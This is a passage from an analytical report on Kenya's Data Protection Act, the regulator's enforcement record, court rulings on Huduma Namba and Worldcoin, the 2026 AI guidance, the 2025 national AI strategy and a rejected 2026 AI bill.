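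The Act also makes it a crime to ignore an enforcement notice, punishable by a fine of up to five million shillings, two years in prison or both. Section 65 entitles victims to compensation, including for distress, with no upper limit, but who can award it is unsettled. Rijo (2026) reported in *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award* that a High Court judge had set aside an award by the regulator because the clinic had not had a hearing. The judge also observed that the Act gives the regulator no express power to decide damages.

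### What the Act does not reach

The Act covers only harm that involves personal data. Farmers who plant at the wrong time because of a wrong AI drought forecast have no claim under it. It also provides no protection against job losses from automation, one of the risks the 2019 Taskforce had named.

A further gap in Section 35 is that it covers only solely automated decisions, which the regulations define as those made "without any human involvement". On a literal reading, a lender could avoid the section by having a clerk approve every refusal the model recommends. The duty to do an impact assessment is harder to avoid, because the regulations do not limit it to solely automated decisions.

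Section 51 exempts processing necessary for national security or the public interest, although some basic principles, such as collecting no more data than necessary, still apply. The regulations count all processing that the national security organs do to carry out their mandate as processing for national security, and under the Constitution those organs include the police. Police facial recognition is therefore among the uses of AI that the Act controls least, though it is also among those that most need outside checks. Bodies other than the security organs can apply to the Cabinet Secretary for an exemption certificate. The public interest exemption extends to "appropriate action" over suspected unlawful activity, which a company could try to use for a fraud-detection algorithm.

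### The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner

The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) registers data controllers, investigates complaints, inspects organisations and issues fines. Kenya had the Act for almost a year before it had a Commissioner. Okwara described the Public Service Commission's advertisement for the post in *Kenya takes important step forward in data protection*. The Commission then had to send three names to the president. Techweez (2020) reported in early November 2020 that Parliament was vetting the nominee, Immaculate Kassait, who took office later that month.

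Critics questioned early on how independent the office could be. An article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, urged the government to end the "seemingly compulsory involvement" of the Cabinet Secretary and national security bodies in the office's work. It also asked for clearer limits on the security and public interest exemptions.

The Act gives some support to both sides. It requires the Commissioner to act independently and allows only a single six-year term, so no Commissioner has to please anyone to be reappointed. Under the wording of section 8, cooperation with security bodies is optional. But the Cabinet Secretary makes the regulations, receives the office's budget estimates and annual reports before they go to the National Assembly, and receives any recommendation to remove the Commissioner. The Cabinet Secretary's ministry also runs many of the digital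 programmes that the ODPC has to regulate. The 2022 regulations only partly met the request for clearer exemptions, because they listed what counts as public interest but made the list broad.

The office's best-known early penalties were small and concerned everyday misuse of data. It fined the phone maker Oppo's Kenyan business five million shillings over a photograph used on Instagram without consent. In September 2023 it announced three more:

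- 4.55 million shillings for Roma School, which had posted pictures of children without their parents' consent;
- 2.975 million for the digital lender Mulla Pride, which had used contact details from third parties to send threatening messages;
- 1.85 million for Casa Vera Lounge, a Nairobi restaurant that had posted a customer's picture.

None of these penalties concerned an algorithm's decision. They are also hard to reconcile with the limit on fines in section 63. If a school counts as an undertaking, a fine of 4.55 million shillings is within that limit only if the school's turnover was at least 455 million.

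### The Huduma card ruling

On 18 November 2020, within days of Kassait taking office, the interior minister announced the rollout of Huduma identity cards. The Katiba Institute, which litigates on constitutional issues, and the legal scholar Yash Pal Ghai asked the High Court to stop the rollout because the state had not carried out an impact assessment.

Section 31 was the government's main difficulty. Its best argument was that officials had collected the data in early 2019, before the Act existed, and courts normally presume that a law does not apply to the past. Justice Ngaah rejected this argument in *Republic v Mucheru, Cabinet Secretary Ministry of Information Communication and Technology* (2021). He reasoned that the right to privacy came from the 2010 Constitution, so section 31 placed no new burden on the state. In his view, the government had "put the cart before the horse" by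 collecting the data first and had to accept the consequences.

On 14 October 2021 the judge quashed the rollout and ordered the government to complete an assessment before processing the data or issuing cards. He did not order it to delete the data or abandon the scheme. Ghai's claim failed because, as someone whose data was at stake, he should have complained to the Commissioner first. The judge let the institute sue because it had no data of its own in the system and so could not use that procedure.

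The case reflects poorly on the regulator's independence. Kassait, who joined as an interested party, argued against the applicants. She said that they should have come to her office first and that the Act did not cover the earlier data collection. The judge found these positions inconsistent, because Kassait was relying on the Act's complaints procedure while denying that the Act applied.

The ruling established that section 31 binds the state, but the government was slow to learn from it. A court also halted the next identity scheme, Maisha Namba, for lack of an assessment, according to the University of Copenhagen's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba*. The halt ended in August 2024, and *Kenya’s Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards* (Diarra, 2026) described the rollout as continuing despite objections over data protection.

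### Worldcoin

Worldcoin tested how well the Act worked against foreign companies. The project, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, scanned people's irises with a device called the Orb and gave them a digital identity and cryptocurrency tokens in return. It aimed to let people prove online that they were human.

The ODPC had concerns well before the public controversy. On 23 June 2022 the Commissioner told the companies to restrict their processing, and they replied that they would carry on, according to the High Court's later judgment, *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023) reported that a court ordered a halt to new biometric processing in August 2023 after the Commissioner complained. The following month the ODPC found Tools for Humanity, the company behind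 the project, liable for breaching the right to privacy, according to CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. The Standard's *Blow to Worldcoin as court orders deletion of data* reported that prosecutors later closed a criminal inquiry without taking action.

The Katiba Institute and four other organisations had meanwhile brought their own case. Justice Aburili ruled against the companies on 5 May 2025. The court found that they had begun collecting iris and facial scans without valid registration and had failed to carry out the assessment that section 31 required, although they said they had submitted one. It also found the consent they relied on invalid, because they had offered tokens for it, disclosed too little, and used operators who often accepted the terms on people's behalf.

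She barred Worldcoin from collecting biometric data in Kenya without a proper assessment and from offering cryptocurrency for consent. She also gave it seven days to delete, under the Commissioner's supervision, the data it had collected unlawfully, according to Katiba Institute, which welcomed the outcome. RegTech Africa reported that the ODPC has since said the company erased all the iris scans from 2023.

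The judgment was a success for the Act's reach abroad, because it applied to companies registered in the United States, Germany, the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands. They objected that they had not been served with papers abroad, but this failed because they had agents and lawyers in Kenya. However, the judgment came almost three years after the Commissioner's first directive. If a company can ignore the Commissioner's instructions for that long, the Commissioner depends heavily on the courts and, in this case, on campaigners willing to go to them.

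### The 2026 guidance on AI

Both cases depended on impact assessments, and the Worldcoin case also depended on registration and consent. Neither applied section 35 to an algorithm's decision. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains the section using invented companies such as "Sokoni Insurance", without citing a decided case. This doesn't prove there were none, but a regulator would normally mention a useful precedent.

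The guidance, issued in July 2026, is meant to close the gap left by token human review. It defines automated decisions as those made without "meaningful" human involvement, and calls for a reviewer with the authority to reverse the outcome. A clerk who approves every refusal would no longer be enough to take a decision outside the definition. However, the regulations still refer to decisions without "any" human involvement, and a guidance note cannot amend them. A lender could argue in court that the older, narrower definition prevails.

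The ODPC also treats inferences as personal data. A credit score or a prediction about someone's health is covered even though the person never supplied it, so people can ask to see it and have errors corrected. For a credit score, they would also be able to request the main factors behind it. Under the guidance, credit scoring is high-risk, and lenders should audit their models regularly for bias.

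It is stricter still on the police, who would need specific statutory authority, an impact assessment and independent oversight to use AI. It rules out real-time biometric surveillance unless a law specifically allows it. Given the Act's security exemption, these may be the hardest parts to enforce.

Developers of generative AI need a lawful basis for the personal data they train on, even if the data is public. They should test whether a model reproduces personal data and reduce the risk of false statements about real people. If they cannot remove someone's data from a trained model, they must document why and find another way to limit the harm.

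The guidance is inconsistent about whether a data protection officer is compulsory. Its table of high-risk uses lists one as "mandatory" for health and biometric systems, but elsewhere it describes the appointment as "strongly advisable". The Act says only that an organisation "may" appoint one. The guidance also leaves the penalties unchanged, so the maximum fine for a large company that ignores it remains five million shillings.

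## From proposals for AI rules to the 2025 strategy

While the ODPC was dealing with misused photographs and phone contacts, other bodies proposed rules for AI itself. None of their proposals had legal force when the ministry launched its strategy in March 2025.

| Date | Proposal and author | Purpose | Position by March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Report on AI and human rights, by the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative | Bring human rights into the debate on AI | Absent from the strategy's review of earlier work |
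| 2023 | AI Practitioners' Guide, by a group of people working in AI | Advise on ethics, skills, standards and data sharing | Cited as a sign of Kenya's readiness for AI |
| 2023 | Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, by the Robotics Society of Kenya | Create a professional body to license practitioners | Still a draft |
| September 2023 | Working group on ICT law reform, by the ministry | Review the laws on ICT | Mentioned in passing as a sign of political will |
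| December 2023 | Commitment under the Open Government Partnership, by the government | Make a public promise that outside reviewers can check | Absent from the strategy's review of earlier work |
| April 2024 | Draft code of practice on AI, by the Kenya Bureau of Standards | Guide organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Still a draft |

The last column is based on the *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030*. The Open Government Partnership is an international body whose member governments agree with civil society groups on action plans that no court enforces.

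### Licences and codes

The Robotics Society's bill was the most ambitious of these proposals. According to the strategy, it lacked meaningful support from government, regulators, civil society and companies.

Licensing AI practitioners could help the public know whom to hold responsible, as it does in medicine, where patients can check that a doctor is registered and a professional body can strike off a bad one. But licensing fits AI poorly. A student can download an open model and adapt it at home, and a lending app may depend on one team that collects data, another that trains the model and a third that installs it. It is unclear which of these people would need a licence. A society of practitioners that issued the licences would also have an interest in keeping newcomers out.

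On 8 April 2024, the Kenya Bureau of Standards, which sets technical standards for products and services, released a draft code for organisations rather than individuals. The code aimed to uphold citizens' rights while companies develop AI. It would take formal effect once published as a legal notice in the Gazette, but its practical effect would still depend largely on whether anyone required companies to follow it. A ministry, for example, could do so through its contracts with suppliers without waiting for Parliament.

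### What experts said about policing

Few of these proposals dealt with policing, where the Data Protection Act is weakest. In June 2024, the New York-based Social Science Research Council published a briefing note on the subject by Job Mwaura of the University of the Witwatersrand. Mwaura drew on interviews in Kenya between September and November 2023 with security experts, lawyers, human rights advocates, ethicists, IT professionals, regulators and civil society representatives.

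The experts stressed Kenya's political history, especially the violence of 2007 and 2008 that followed a disputed presidential election. They warned that AI systems insensitive to local customs could alienate some communities or target them unfairly. This fear is reasonable for predictive policing, which uses past records to forecast crime. If the police watched one community more closely in the past, their records will contain more of its offences, and the software may send officers back there.

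Mwaura found that experts "mostly agree" that guidelines should put human rights first and explicitly prohibit unlawful surveillance and discrimination. They also wanted the guidelines reviewed regularly to keep up with the technology. Mwaura recommended drafting the guidelines with community leaders, training police and judges, and setting up independent boards to review how the state uses AI.

The study is a useful list of concerns but a weak measure of opinion, because Mwaura did not report the number of interviewees or break down their answers by profession. A breakdown would have been particularly valuable for showing whether the security experts accepted the same limits on surveillance as the human rights advocates. Guidelines are also a weak way to limit surveillance, since a police force that already benefits from a security exemption could ignore them.

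### The dispute over timing

Kenyans who followed AI disagreed about when to regulate it. Some wanted AI laws early, others thought existing law was enough for the time being, and the ministry chose to write a strategy first. The disagreement continued in the consultation for the strategy, where some online survey respondents wanted clear policies, laws and a national strategy from the outset, while others wanted AI to develop before it was regulated. People at town hall meetings asked for unified legal frameworks, and focus group members warned that overregulation could stifle innovation, particularly in small companies.

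One argument for regulating AI early is that systems are hard to undo once they are in use. Kenya learned this from Huduma Namba, for which the state collected millions of people's data before assessing the risks. Clear rules may also help business. The ministry argued that uncertainty over regulation deters investment and makes some industries and public bodies reluctant to adopt AI. But an early law has to regulate products that few officials have seen working, and a company with five employees will find it harder to comply than Safaricom.

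Relying on existing law avoids some of these problems, because the regulator, the courts and some decided cases already exist. The ministry described the Data Protection Act and the Consumer Protection Act as a foundation for dealing with AI. But existing law leaves gaps, because the Data Protection Act applies only to personal data, and its section 35 only to decisions that a machine makes alone.

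A strategy lets the government settle its aims before it drafts rules. It can also bring agencies together, which was needed: the ministry found that several bodies were working on AI regulation without a unified approach. But a strategy creates no duties, so anyone an algorithm harms before rules are in place must rely on existing law.

The three positions are therefore largely compatible. The ODPC could enforce the Act while the ministry wrote its strategy, and Parliament could have closed a narrow gap, such as the one in section 35, without passing a general AI law. The main disagreement was over whether Kenya needed a new regulator and new offences before it had set its goals for AI.

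### How the ministry made the strategy

Work on the strategy began in April 2024, according to CIPIT's *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030*. The ministry first held three workshops for a large group of people involved in AI, who discussed the vision, principles and main topics. They then voted for a smaller working group, which met four times in person and twice online.

The drafting team, led by Timothy Waema of the University of Nairobi, reviewed other countries' strategies. In Kenya, it interviewed officials and development agencies, ran focus groups with industry, academia and civil society, and held town hall meetings at innovation hubs in the counties. It then presented its work at two workshops, one for the public sector and one for people working in AI.

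The ministry's online survey drew answers from 17 of Kenya's 47 counties, mostly from people in academia, civil society and business. The *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* does not give the number of respondents, interviews, focus groups or town halls, so readers cannot tell how widely the ministry consulted. The online survey would also have missed most people without internet access, who were a majority of the population by the ministry's figures.

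The annex lists 24 members of the working group. Four came from GIZ, the German government's development agency, three from the ICT ministry and two from Safaricom. Others came from Microsoft, the Ministry of Defence, the Kenya Bankers Association, law firms, AI companies and research centres. The group was broader than the 2018 Taskforce, but it still had nobody from a human rights organisation, and nobody from the ODPC.

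The drafting team's method may help to explain the regulator's absence. It sorted interested parties by their influence over the strategy and their interest in it:

- Developers, researchers and investors "must be involved".
- Citizens, whom the team counted as customers alongside companies and ministries, were to be "involved periodically".
- Regulators, including the ODPC, were to be kept informed.

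The team rated the regulators' influence as high but their interest as low. The low rating for interest was odd in the case of the ODPC, which already enforced the country's only rule on automated decisions.

Foreign governments paid for much of the work. The European Union and the German development ministry financed it through GIZ, which also had a seat on the eight-member steering committee. The Kenyan ministry also thanked Canada's International Development Research Centre and the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office for their support. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international network, managed the project. The foreign funding does not show that foreigners chose the content, for which the Kenyan ministry took sole responsibility. Still, the drafters listed heavy reliance on international funding as a weakness of Kenyan AI and thought it might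 limit its autonomy.

The January 2025 draft, *Kenya National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025* (2025), came from Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy. Its opening chapters are close to those of the final version, but the ministry made some useful changes. It added a warning about cyberattacks, disinformation and unauthorised surveillance, and gave data sovereignty more prominence in the summary. It also filled in the definition of data privacy, which the draft had left blank, and tied it to the constitutional right.

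CIPIT reported that the ministry also called for public comments. The strategy's account of its methods doesn't mention this, so readers cannot see what people asked for or what the ministry rejected. The strategy's statement that stakeholders were "largely in agreement" was already in the January draft, so it cannot reflect their response to that draft.

More than 500 people from government, industry and academia attended the strategy's launch in Nairobi on 27 March 2025, according to BMZ Digital.Global's *Poised to be an AI powerhouse*. The article praised an "in-depth, participatory process" and quoted Melissa Omino, CIPIT's director, in support. Neither source is independent, because the site belongs to the German ministry that helped pay for the strategy and Omino was the drafting team's legal expert.

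### What the strategy kept and dropped

The *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* mentions the Taskforce twice. Its legal chapter lists the 2019 report among earlier policy efforts, and a later table cites the Taskforce's creation as evidence of political will. The drafters took from the report only a general point about balancing innovation and competition against the protection of consumers, markets and human life. They did not discuss its twelve recommendations or explain what had happened to them. CIPIT counted the report among the core documents that informed the strategy, but the text gives only weak support for this. The Digital Master Plan had more influence, because it had called for the strategy and listed subjects for it to cover, including safety, ethics, access to datasets and standards.

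Several older ideas did return, whether or not the drafters took them from the earlier documents.

| Earlier idea | Treatment in the 2025 strategy |
|---|---|
| Regulatory sandboxes, from the Blueprint and the Taskforce | Kept, as a way to learn what AI rules and standards should contain |
| A standing group of experts, from the Taskforce | No direct equivalent, but a proposed national AI risk and safety institute could do some of the same work |
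| More local data, from the Taskforce | Expanded into data quality standards and local data labs |
| Keeping Kenyan data in Kenya, from the ICT policy | Kept, with stronger requirements on where data are stored |
| Impact assessments, from the Data Protection Act | Extended to a mandatory ethical assessment of AI in the public sector |
| Technical standards, from the draft code | Kept, with safety audits and checks that products conform |
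| Licences for practitioners, from the Robotics Society | Dropped |
| Blockchain for land, elections and public records, from the Taskforce | Dropped |

The most striking change is in the role of blockchain, which was the Taskforce's main answer to corruption. The 2025 strategy mentions it only as one of several technologies that AI might improve, along with 3D printing and virtual reality. The strategy also omits the Taskforce's proposals for coin offerings and a digital currency.

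The ethical assessment could become the strategy's most valuable addition. Unlike section 31 of the Act, it would also apply to systems that don't use personal data, so it could cover a faulty drought forecast. The ministry also proposed a way for citizens to complain about AI, perhaps through the ombudsman. It made security a priority sector but did not propose specific limits on police use of AI or the independent review boards that Mwaura had recommended.

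The ministry described existing statutes on data protection, cybercrime, intellectual property and consumer rights as "insufficient" for AI, although it called the legal framework "robust" in another table in the same chapter. A law can be robust for data protection and still leave gaps for AI, but the ministry did not go through the statutes and list the harms they missed, though such a list would have been the natural starting point for a bill.

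The ministry also overstated the international trend. It reported that the number of countries with laws mentioning AI had risen from 25 in 2022 to 127 in 2023. But those are the numbers of countries whose laws Stanford University's annual AI Index searched for its 2022 and 2023 editions, so the increase probably reflects a wider search. Many countries were writing AI rules, but Kenya was not as far behind as the figures suggest.

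The governance plan favours gradual regulation. The ministry would write a national policy on AI and emerging technologies, introduce a "soft regulatory framework" and review existing laws on employment, intellectual property and cybercrime. An AI act would come later, "as AI matures in Kenya". This order is defensible because sandboxes and audits could show which rules are needed before Parliament makes them permanent. But the ministry set no test for maturity, so opponents of an AI act can argue at any point that the sector is still too young. The governance table also has no column for deadlines or responsible agencies.

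The measures of progress are also weak because they count laws and rules without assessing their quality. The ministry would measure progress on legislation by the number of laws it had reviewed and enacted, and progress on safety by the number of standards and regulations it had adopted.

### The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026

Karen Nyamu, a nominated senator, proposed to legislate before the national policy was finished. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, described three bodies that her Artificial Intelligence Bill would create:

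- an AI Commissioner's office to register AI systems, audit them, investigate complaints and enforce the law;
- an AI Authority to set standards and run sandboxes for start-ups;
- an advisory committee to brief the government on risks and trends.

The bill proposed fines of up to five million shillings or a percentage of annual turnover. It also created criminal offences, including one for harmful deepfakes, with prison terms of up to two years. Ngugi called it Kenya's first attempt at a dedicated AI law, which is true only if the Robotics Society's earlier draft is excluded.

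By 16 October 2026 the Senate's ICT committee had rejected the bill. Its members thought heavy fines, criminal liability and ongoing compliance duties would drive local developers out of a young market. Ngugi found the concern reasonable because many Kenyan AI companies are start-ups that adapt open-source tools and have little money for lawyers. However, Ngugi pointed out that the rejection left the gap in the law unfilled.

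The Data Protection Act already sets the same limits of five million shillings and two years in prison, which weakens the committee's objection to the penalties. The strength of that objection also depends on whether the bill applied the higher or the lower of its two limits on fines. The committee had a stronger case on compliance, since a small start-up might have to register its systems and prepare for audits even if the systems posed little risk. The bill would also have added three bodies to a field that the ministry already considered fragmented, and the commissioner's work would have overlapped with the ODPC's.

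On 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill, arguing that AI legislation should wait for a national policy. This objection goes further than the earlier one about penalties. Nyamu could address the complaint about penalties by lowering the fines and exempting small companies, but amending her bill would not resolve the new objection, because the ministry has yet to finish the national policy.

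The wait could be long, as the ministry missed its June target for the policy, which Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?* (2026) still described as a draft on 21 August. The committee's position also gives the ministry considerable power over Parliament's timetable, because a delay to the policy now delays the law. The full Senate makes the final decision on the recommendation, and no vote had been reported by 5 December 2026.
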